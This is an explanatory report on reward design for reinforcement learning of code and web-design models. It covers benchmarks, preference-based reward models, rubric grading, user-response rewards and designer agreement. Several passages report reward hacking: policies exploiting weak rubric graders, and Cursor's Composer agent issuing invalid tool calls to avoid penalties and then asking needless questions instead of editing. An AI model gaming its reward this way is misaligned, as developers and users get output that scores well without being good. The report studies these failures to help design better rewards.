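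FrontierCode measures quality more carefully, and its scores have the structure that Masud and colleagues recommend. For each task, maintainers list the faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and a patch with any of them scores zero. Other patches earn weighted points for qualities such as readability. The grading program runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail, which would have caught the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. It also adapts its own tests to superficial differences, such as a function's name, so that a valid patch doesn't fail for differing from the human one. A language model grades style and readability against written instructions, much as a rubric reward does in training.

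The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At that rate, the 1,952 bugs that Cui and colleagues trained on would take about 78,000 hours. Each task's writers also tried to cheat their own grading rules and closed the gaps they found. During RL, every attempt would be another chance for the policy to find such a gap.

### Scores of newer models

Benchmarks that only check whether code passes tests have little room left to measure progress. Cui and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two models score 69.2% and 79.2%.

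Scores that include code quality started much lower and have risen quickly. When Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored about 30% on the hardest set, up from about 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition's engineers first suspected a bug, but the score matched their experience using the model. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* shows that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks by early October.

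The gap between working code and code that maintainers would want has therefore probably narrowed since METR's study, though it remains wide on hard tasks. The size of the change is uncertain. The October score comes from a revised benchmark that gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Patches that fail a correctness check also score zero, so some of the rise may come from models fixing more bugs, not from better style. Cognition sells a coding agent and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in the results.

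Having maintainers review patches blind, as METR did, would be a better test of the newer models. It could also show whether a model writes better code than the maintainers do, but experts would have to compare both versions side by side and choose the one they prefer. FrontierCode can't show this, because a perfect score would mean only that a model's patches meet the maintainers' standard.

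## Human judgement and user response as the reward

People can pick the better of two versions of almost anything, including work that no program can check. Developers turn these choices into a reward by training a model to predict them, or they write down what good work should contain and have a model grade each attempt. They can also skip the judging and reward whatever users accept, keep or buy.

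### Turning choices into a score

To make a reward for web pages, a developer could have the policy write many pages for the neighbourhood bakery and other businesses, show people two pages at a time, and record which one each person prefers. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is usually a language model altered to output a single score instead of the next token.

The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If page A has the score $r_A$ and page B has the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

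$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either design when their scores are equal, a 70% chance for a design that leads by 0.85, and a 95% chance for one that leads by 3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose 70 of 100 people preferred a blue design to an alternative, and the model starts by scoring both equally. Each of the 70 choices pushes the blue design's score up and each of the other 30 pushes it down, until its lead settles near 0.85. Adding ten to every score wouldn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Because the reward model is a neural network, it can also score pages that nobody has compared.

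RL then works as it did for the median function. Eight pages get eight scores, and the pages that score above the average become more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study by OpenAI researchers, also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the policy that RL started with:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the policy before RL, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an output 100 times as likely as before, its score drops by $4.6\beta$. The penalty is there because people have compared only outputs like the starting policy's, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on anything else.

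### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

The OpenAI researchers tried this method on Reddit posts, whose writers often end a long post with a summary of a sentence or two. A policy first learned to imitate those summaries. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL trained the policy on the reward model's scores. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Length can affect these preferences, but after the researchers adjusted for it, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

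According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the larger model could also summarise news articles, although neither the labellers' comparisons nor the RL included any. Labellers rated its summaries above human-written ones once length was taken into account.

RL therefore took a policy past the examples it had begun by copying, on a task with no exact score. However, a commentary on the study, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, points out that the human summaries varied in quality, so beating them does not make the model superhuman. The researchers also did not ask the labellers to write summaries of their own. But the method only needed labellers who could tell which of two summaries was better, and people can often do that for work they couldn't have produced themselves.

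### Whether raters set a ceiling

Silver and Sutton argue that rewards based on human judgement usually lead to an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system cannot discover better strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. The summarisation result shows that a system trained this way can do better than what people write, but it may still be limited by what people recognise as good, as Silver and Sutton argue. Suppose an average chess player rates individual moves, and the policy finds a brilliant sacrifice that only 1% of players would see. The rater notices a lost piece and marks the move down, so training makes it rarer. If the reward came from the result of the game, training would make it more common.

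Raters become less useful as the pages they compare get closer in quality. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and one page scores 1 point higher than another, they pick the better page 73% of the time. A statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference then needs about 34 choices. If the difference is 0.1 points, they pick the better page only 52.5% of the time and the test needs about 3,100 choices. Each further improvement therefore takes more comparisons to detect as the policy nears the limit of what raters can distinguish. Once raters favour the worse page, collecting more choices only makes the test more likely to select it.

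Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on people's judgement of an action before they see its consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that it will be good is prejudging. Silver and Sutton would accept the word of someone who ate the cake and said whether it was tasty as a "grounded" reward, because that person is reporting a consequence. By the same reasoning, a visitor's response to the bakery's page is grounded, unlike a designer's verdict on a screenshot.

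Human judgement measures some qualities more directly than others. Part of what makes a web page good is that people like looking at it, so their judgement of that part is close to what the developer wants to measure. A rater who judges whether a library will be easy to extend in three years is making a prediction, and it can be wrong.

### Pushing a reward model too far

A policy can start to go wrong well below the raters' limit, because the reward model copies the raters imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Collecting enough human choices was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a policy against a small model's score and checked the results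 with the large one.

The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose, peaked and then fell. This is over-optimisation. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues sampled $n$ outputs and kept the one with the highest small-model score. The gain in true quality followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selection moves the outputs from the original policy's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 150 outputs then gains 1.0, which is the peak. Keeping the best of about 22,000 gains only 0.75, because by then the winner is often an output that the small model badly overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. RL produced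 a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

The fall points to errors that concentrate in high-scoring outputs, like the bonus for large photos in the earlier example of a biased judge. Random error alone would not produce it. If the judge's score were the true quality plus well-behaved random noise, and the two varied equally, about half of any lead in the score would be real, so choosing a higher score would always bring some gain in quality.

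Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make over-optimisation worse. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

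How much better can a policy get with a given number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of possible outputs follows a bell curve:

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in average quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to any one request. If $p$ is 1% and $K$ is large, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million raise the limit to about 4.5. More data keeps raising the limit, but by less and less. Even a gain of 3.9 standard deviations is large, since only about one output in 20,000 from the original policy would be that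 good.

Aouad and colleagues checked the formula by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of $M$. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to $M$ or to its square root fitted much worse. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the choices.

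Neither study used human choices for its measurements, and both fixed the comparisons in advance. A developer can instead train a policy, collect new comparisons on its improved pages and train again. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. The gap is important because repeated rounds would show people the pages that the reward model had begun to overrate.

### Grading against a list of criteria

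A reward model gives a score without reasons, but with a rubric reward a developer can see what the policy is earning points for. For each request, somebody lists criteria and gives each one a weight. A language model decides which criteria the output meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total. If a bakery page can earn 3 points for opening hours, 2 for an order button and 1 for a photo of the bread, a page missing only the photo gets 5 out of 6, or about 0.83.

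The grader can be wrong about whether a page meets a criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, regraded the answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria for which the trained model had just started to get credit but which all three panel models marked as unmet.

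| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader run in medicine, nearly two-thirds of the policy's newly gained credit was undeserved. The grader made three kinds of error about equally often: it gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never stated, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

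A better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

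Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward adding things. Criteria that an answer meets by including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated or misleading. Their evidence is a correlation, and the panel members are models that may share blind spots, but the explanation is plausible for design too. Anybody can list what a bakery's page should include, and a policy trained on that list would be rewarded for cramming in every item.

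Researchers can show that a flaw in the judge causes the damage by adding one deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. Their model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1. In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. In the others it took between 68 and 478 steps, and it generally learned sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. If the same holds for design, a judge that overvalues large photos or generous white space would be especially easy to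 exploit, because these features appear on many good pages.

Developers often have a language model write the rubrics as well. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials of prevention. On one criterion, a model-written rubric gave full marks for the answer "0.0%", wrongly treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer, which said the evidence gave no such number, scored 36.

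Across 150 questions, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 of the harder questions, they exploited none of the rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence did and did not support. These rates are rough because they depend on the system that decides whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that system, keeping the same rubrics, answers and scores for one model, the rate on the harder questions was 33%, 76% or 67%.

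### Remedies for rubric hacking

The simplest remedy is a stronger grader, but it costs more. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained with a judge that cost about a twentieth as much as the stronger one they used for checking. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

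Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at a task are scored on the same shortened list, so their scores stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns reward every time. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Late in training, the method raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise the model could still earn reward for the same trick through a near-copy of a missing criterion.

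Dropping criteria mostly protected gains the policy had already made. The medical model's best score at any point in training was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% with all of them kept. A developer who had stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have done nearly as well, so part of the problem is knowing when to stop training.

A developer cannot use the training judge's score to see when answers stop improving, because that score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In the runs with a weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. All this evidence comes from written answers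 to medical, science and instruction-following tasks, and from policies no larger than 32 billion parameters.

### Rewarding what users accept and keep

Users are harder to fool than a rubric, and they are already judging the product. Cursor, the coding company behind the Composer models, has trained two products on their responses. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion's chance of being accepted is $p$, its expected reward is

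$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The policy therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor released each new version to users and collected the data for the next one within two hours. Data was plentiful because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

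The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$). The model interrupted programmers less often, but these results aren't evidence that it had learned to write anything it couldn't write already.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent for larger jobs, on user responses. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, trains on them, tests the new version for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. In a comparison tested on live users, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

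Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor had been discarding any attempt in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't punish it for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

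Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users, so each attempt amounts to a bug report. That seems right when the cheating annoys people. But Cursor caught the agent asking too many questions by monitoring how often it made edits, and a developer who wasn't watching that number could have missed the problem. Users can also keep bad code, just as maintainers merged agents' changes that later needed fixing.

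### How many visitors a comparison takes

A company with hundreds of millions of requests a day can learn from small differences in behaviour. Most web pages have far fewer visitors. Suppose 2.0% of the people who see one version of a page buy something, and 2.2% buy from another version, a relative improvement of a tenth. With the same risks of error as before, the number of visitors needed for each version is

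$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With $p_1=0.020$ and $p_2=0.022$, this comes to about 80,000 visitors per version, or 160,000 in total. If the neighbourhood bakery's site gets 100 visitors a day, the comparison takes more than four years. Tab handles 160,000 requests in about 35 seconds. A bigger improvement takes far fewer visitors to detect, about 1,100 per version if the second version sold to 4% of visitors.

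RL doesn't have to settle each comparison before it moves on. A policy can train on noisy rewards if it makes enough attempts, which is why Cursor uses large batches. The attempts can also come from different sites. If 1,600 bakeries each had 100 visitors a day, a policy that designed all their pages would get its 160,000 visitors in one day. It would learn what tends to sell bread, but very little about what suits a particular bakery.

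A reward model or rubric scores every page fairly consistently in seconds, but its errors are systematic and the policy learns to exploit them. Sales are hard to fake but extremely noisy. Silver and Sutton propose combining the two approaches. A neural network would turn measurable signals into a reward suited to the user's goal, and occasional reports of user satisfaction would correct the network over time. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of automatic training. They report no experiment, and they acknowledge that people game one another's targets too, so nothing guarantees that the reward will match what the user wants.

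### Late results and misleading measures

Some results take too long to train on. Silver and Sutton mention that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however quickly an AI system designs it. Flaws in a software library's design can also be slow to appear. If they take two years, a policy gets one round of feedback in the time Composer could complete about 3,500 five-hour rounds. Building a thousand libraries at once would give more data per round, but the policy still couldn't test what it had learned until the next round. By then, other programmers would have changed the libraries, and it would be hard to tell which early decisions had helped or hurt.

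Jackson and colleagues expect even ordinary agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished job.

A developer can instead reward an early sign of success, such as how many programmers adopt the library in its first month. But training can raise that sign without improving quality, even if the two normally rise together. GitHub's *The road to better completions* gives an example from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. GitHub had optimised it for the highest possible acceptance rate, and realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then added other targets, including how many of the accepted characters stay in the programmer's code.

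Clicks can mislead in the same way. Suppose 6% of people click on an exaggerated headline, and one in ten of those finishes the article. A plainer headline gets clicks from 4%, and half of those finish. A reward for clicks favours the exaggerated headline, although more than three times as many people finish the article with the plainer one.

Sales are closer to what the bakery's owner wants, but the reward depends on the period measured. A false notice that only three loaves are left might bring in extra orders this week but lose the shop some regular customers by the end of the year. A policy trained on this week's orders would learn to put the notice on every page.

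## Training models to design web pages

Most small businesses' websites get too few visitors for a model to learn from their sales. Researchers who train models to design web pages therefore rely on automatic checks and AI judges, and some also ask professional designers to compare the results. But designers often disagree with one another, which limits what any of these rewards can measure.

### What designers agree on

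In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, judge posters, logos and other graphics from four image-generating models. For each of nine criteria, one of the groups ranked the four models' answers to 80 briefs.

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two designers rank everything in the same order and averages 0 when they rank at random. Given the same two designs, two designers pick the same one with probability $(1+\tau)/2$.

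| Criterion | τ | Chance that two designers pick the same design |
|---|---|---|
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| Choice and spacing of type | 0.119 | 56% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Layout matches the brief | 0.182 | 59% |
| Requested text appears correctly | 0.224 | 61% |

The same analysis of ordinary people's film ratings gives 61%. Designers agreed only modestly even on the text, probably because good image models often get the text right, which leaves little difference between the options.

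Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers share a weak common preference, obscured by individual variation. The designers did not seem to split into groups with opposing tastes, which would often have made majority votes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Such circles appeared on 6% to 15% of briefs, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected from random rankings. A reward model could therefore learn something from the designers' choices, but it would need many of them.

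Nine existing AI judges agreed with the majority of the five designers between 50% and 54% of the time, little or no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 61%.

Designers agree somewhat more about interfaces, at least simple ones. According to *DesignPref* (2025), two trained designers preferred the same version of a screen 62.4% of the time. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports the same overall rate, with 72% agreement on forms but only about 54% to 57% on login screens and media players. A form has a structured layout and a clear main action, so its faults are easier to name.

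### Deciding what may enter the reward

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reward only the qualities on which designers agree. They check each page in five layers:

- Pass-or-fail checks establish that the page builds, displays and works, and that the policy has not cheated.
- A program measures the displayed page at four screen widths, looking at qualities such as text contrast and spacing.
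- Two AI judges grade the page against a rubric written for its brief. One reads the code and measurements, and the other sees a screenshot.
- An AI judge compares the page with other attempts at the same task.
- Three to five senior designers compare pages without knowing which system made them.

Choubey and colleagues use the designers' verdicts to decide which measurements and rubric items can enter the reward, but not as part of the reward itself. Each candidate must match the designers' choices on at least 85% of the page pairs that it can distinguish. When the researchers break one design principle on a page and then repair it, the candidate's score must fall and then recover at least 90% of the time. It must not score a page built to exploit it above one that designers liked in more than 20% of trials. Its result must also be the same at least 90% of the time when the researchers repeat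 the measurement.

A measure of contested taste will almost always fail the 85% rule. Suppose 60% of all designers prefer one page in each pair. A majority of a five-designer panel would choose that page only 68% of the time, so even a measure that always picked the page most designers prefer would fail.

Seven of the 16 page measurements passed: contrast, visual hierarchy, adaptation to different screens, accessibility, and consistency of spacing, type sizes and components. Measures of alignment, line length and colour palette failed. Six of the ten rubric dimensions passed, but writing quality and overall craft did not. The researchers could not test whether pages committed to a clear artistic direction, because they had only 240 pairs of pages and estimated they needed about 385 for each dimension.

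Composition had the weakest coverage, with only one of its four measurements admitted. The missing measurements also weakened some of those that passed. For example, a policy can raise its score for consistent spacing by making every gap on the page the same size. A measurement of whether related items sat close together would fall in response, but it was among the nine that failed.

### The reward for one page

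The admitted scores combine as

$$R=G\cdot\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_kS_k-P\Big)$$

where $G$ is 1 if the page passes every pass-or-fail check and 0 otherwise, $S_k$ is each score, $w_k$ is its weight, and $P$ is a penalty for bloated pages and extra turns. Choubey and colleagues work through an example in which the policy had to build a page from a brief.

| Part of the reward | Score | Weight | Contribution |
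|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests, 13 of 14 passed | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.093 |
| Measurements of the displayed page | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.267 |
| Rubric | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.228 |
| Comparisons with other attempts | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.201 |
| Penalty | | | −0.020 |
| Total | | | 0.77 |

The comparison score is the share of matches the page won in a small tournament. The tournament has 12 matches among eight attempts, so each attempt is in about three, and this page won two of its matches. The score separates pages whose other scores are equal, but it can't show whether all eight improved since the previous round, because it only compares them with each other.

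### Results with designers as judges

Choubey and colleagues trained a code model with 4 billion parameters. The model works on a page for up to 20 turns, and it cannot see the page but can ask for a written description of how it displays. Many of the tasks start from a finished page that a program has damaged, for example by weakening the contrast or making the spacing inconsistent. The instruction describes only the symptom, and a hidden grader checks whether the page follows the broken design principle again. Any correct repair earns full credit, whereas SWE-RL rewards resemblance to the human patch.

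The software also adjusts the difficulty to keep the policy's success rate near one half. As a result, 86% of the groups of eight contained both successes and failures, compared with 55% in a simpler version of the training that used a fixed set of tasks.

The researchers compared the trained model with the original model, the original model with an automatically improved prompt, and a simpler version in which the model writes a page in one go. Their Taste Index averages six scores, including legibility, visual hierarchy and how much of the brief the page follows. They held some types of task out of training.

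| Measure | Original model | Better prompt | One-go training | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste Index, familiar tasks | 0.630 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.795 |
| Taste Index, unseen tasks | 0.598 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.700 |
| Designers' choices against the original, unseen tasks | – | 55% | 53% | 60% |
| Variety between pages, unseen tasks | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The Taste Index overlaps with the training reward, so part of its rise shows only that the policy learned what it was rewarded for. The designers' blind choices are better evidence. On unseen tasks, they preferred the trained model's page to the original model's in 60% of 400 comparisons (95% confidence interval 55% to 65%), a real but modest advantage.

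A better prompt gave part of the same benefit without training. Designers preferred the trained model's pages to those made with the better prompt in 55% of 200 comparisons, a lead small enough to be chance.

The trained model was also much better at revising a page than at writing one in a single attempt. Without its tools, it kept only 35% of its gain and scored the same as the model trained to write pages in one attempt. Its largest gains came on tasks with exact checks, such as repairing planted design faults, where its score rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

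The reward still had loopholes. When asked to improve a page after a critique, the policy could earn 0.46 by changing nothing, because an untouched page can beat attempts that made it worse. The researchers propose scoring how much the page improves instead.

### AI judges as the main reward

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, relied more heavily on AI judges. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, AesCoder, on 358,000 examples of charts and web pages that stronger models had written, then trained it with GRPO. During RL, a program checked the code, GPT-5 scored a screenshot, and an AI agent clicked through the page to see whether it responded.

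On OpenDesign, the researchers' own benchmark of 840 page requests, the original model scored 73.3 for appearance. Imitation raised this to 78.1 and RL to 81.9, just above the 81.0 scored by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Choubey and colleagues' model scored 78.4. GPT-5 grades the benchmark by the same method that supplied AesCoder's reward, so some of AesCoder's gain may come from learning what GPT-5 scores highly. In a separate evaluation, people preferred AesCoder's pages to those of two larger open models.

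GPT-5's preferences do resemble people's. Three professors and seven graduate students compared 200 pairs of pages, and two of these people agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, while GPT-5 agreed with them 80.9% of the time. It may seem odd that a model agrees with people more than they agree with one another, but simple arithmetic can produce this. Suppose each person gives a shared verdict 80.6% of the time and errs independently otherwise. Leaving ties aside, two people then agree with a probability of

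$$0.806^2+0.194^2\approx0.687$$

A judge that always gave the shared verdict would agree with each rater 80.6% of the time. The observed figures fit a judge that can predict what these raters typically like. But the pages came from ten models of very different quality, so many of the choices may have been easy. In *TASTE*, professional designers comparing the output of four strong image models gave much less consistent verdicts, and the AI judges did barely better than guessing.

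Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write multi-page websites. The model fills in a ready-made template, which prevents many basic errors. A site that doesn't build gets no points. Otherwise, GPT-4o gives it up to 5 points based on screenshots, and it gets another 0.1 if it runs without errors and 0.1 if the model laid out its reasoning in the required format.

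| Model | Sites that display | Sites that pass interaction tests | Appearance out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.6% | 1.6% | 2.73 |
| WebGen-R1 | 95.9% | 29.2% | 3.94 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 46.5% | 3.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 57.7% | 3.90 |

WebGen-R1's sites got the highest marks for appearance, but they passed the interaction tests only about half as often as Claude's. The reward helps explain this, because appearance can earn 50 times as much as running without errors, and a button that does nothing may not cause an error. As with AesCoder, the same model judged appearance in training and in testing.

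To check the reward, three front-end developers rated 101 of the generated sites. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.762 with the reward, so the reward accounted for about 58% of the variation in the ratings. The unexplained variation leaves room for a policy to raise its reward without making better sites, as the experiments on rubric hacking showed for written answers.

### Following the brief

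RL may improve designs mainly by making them match the client's request. In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write better prompts for an unchanged image generator. The reward averaged measures such as whether the requested words appeared, how closely the colours matched the brief, and whether the design had the right number of elements.

With the weaker of two image generators, training raised the score for correct text from 0.446 to 0.643 and the score for having the number of elements the brief specified from 0.307 to 0.612. An automatic measure of beauty changed little, from 0.387 to 0.427 with the weaker generator and from 0.418 to 0.415 with the stronger. Deganutti and colleagues say that the trained model followed the specification more closely but did not consistently produce more attractive images. The reward made this likely, since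 the beauty measure carried only a fifteenth of the weight. However, scores from a model trained to predict people's preferences were clearly higher after training, although that model was also part of the reward.

*CommerceVibe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from an Alibaba team, gives stronger evidence because professional designers judged its results. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make product advertisements as web pages. Part of the reward came from exact rules, such as that text must not overlap and products must be visible. The rest came from an AI judge that rated qualities such as visual appeal. The team also penalised advertisements with hardly any text, because the model could otherwise pass the text checks by leaving the words out.

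Five designers who work in online retail rated advertisements for 1,300 products or sets of products without knowing which system had made them.

| System | Designers' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 |
| After imitating 28,568 examples | 81.6 |
| Then RL with the AI judge only | 84.4 |
| Then RL with the rules only | 87.3 |
| Then RL with both | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 |

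Imitation produced most of the improvement, and RL added 8.4 points. Designers rated the model higher after training on rules alone than after training on the AI judge alone, which suggests that much of what they disliked was poor execution. For advertisements with several products, training on the AI judge alone lowered the designers' rating from 78.2 to 75.5. Training on both worked best, though on those advertisements it beat GPT-5.5 by only half a point.

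### Why the pages look alike

A model can improve each page and still make all its pages look the same. The sameness begins before RL. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, note that AI systems tend to reproduce the dominant styles in their training data, and argue that effortless generation adds to the problem. People who can get a finished page from one request have little reason to question the default design.

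RL also pushes models toward a single style, because it scores each page separately. Suppose one style earns an average of 0.72 from a judge and ten other styles each earn 0.70. The policy with the highest expected reward uses the first style for a bakery, a law firm and a museum. Each page scores well, and the reward does not account for their similarity.

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs that paint watercolour flowers. The first reward combined nine signals, including five scores from AI judges. It levelled off at about 0.65, and by then every attempt was the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals.

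The five judges' scores were closely correlated with one another (0.85 to 0.95). Another third of the reward depended on the length of the code, and the model was already receiving all of it by step 30. The only signal that still varied much between paintings made up only a tenth of the reward.

Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated images by hand and built a pool of reference paintings from them. Under a new, simpler reward, an AI judge compared each attempt with two paintings from the pool and chose the better one. The model passed a reward of 0.65 three times faster than before and kept improving, and its programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. The two rewards use different scales and are hard to compare, so the change in the paintings matters more than the speed. The new reward also replaced the judges' shared taste with one person's, and a model had made the reference paintings.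 Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* is an attempt to reproduce the project with public data and code.

Choubey and colleagues saw a milder form of the same pressure. They wrote two measures of sameness, one that detects common default choices and one that calculates how far a page's style is from the original model's average. They could not use either in the reward, because an unusual page is not necessarily a good one and so the measures could not match the designers' preferences. On tasks that asked for a particular artistic direction, 80% of the reward came from AI judges, which favoured conventional designs. Variety between pages fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.454, and was the only one of the study's seven targets that the trained model missed.

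Prompting did better on variety. The improved prompt told the original model to commit to an explicit direction, and the model's variety score rose to 0.53. Choubey and colleagues suggest rewarding a page for matching the direction the brief requests, which a judge could check without liking that direction. This would help only if the briefs varied.

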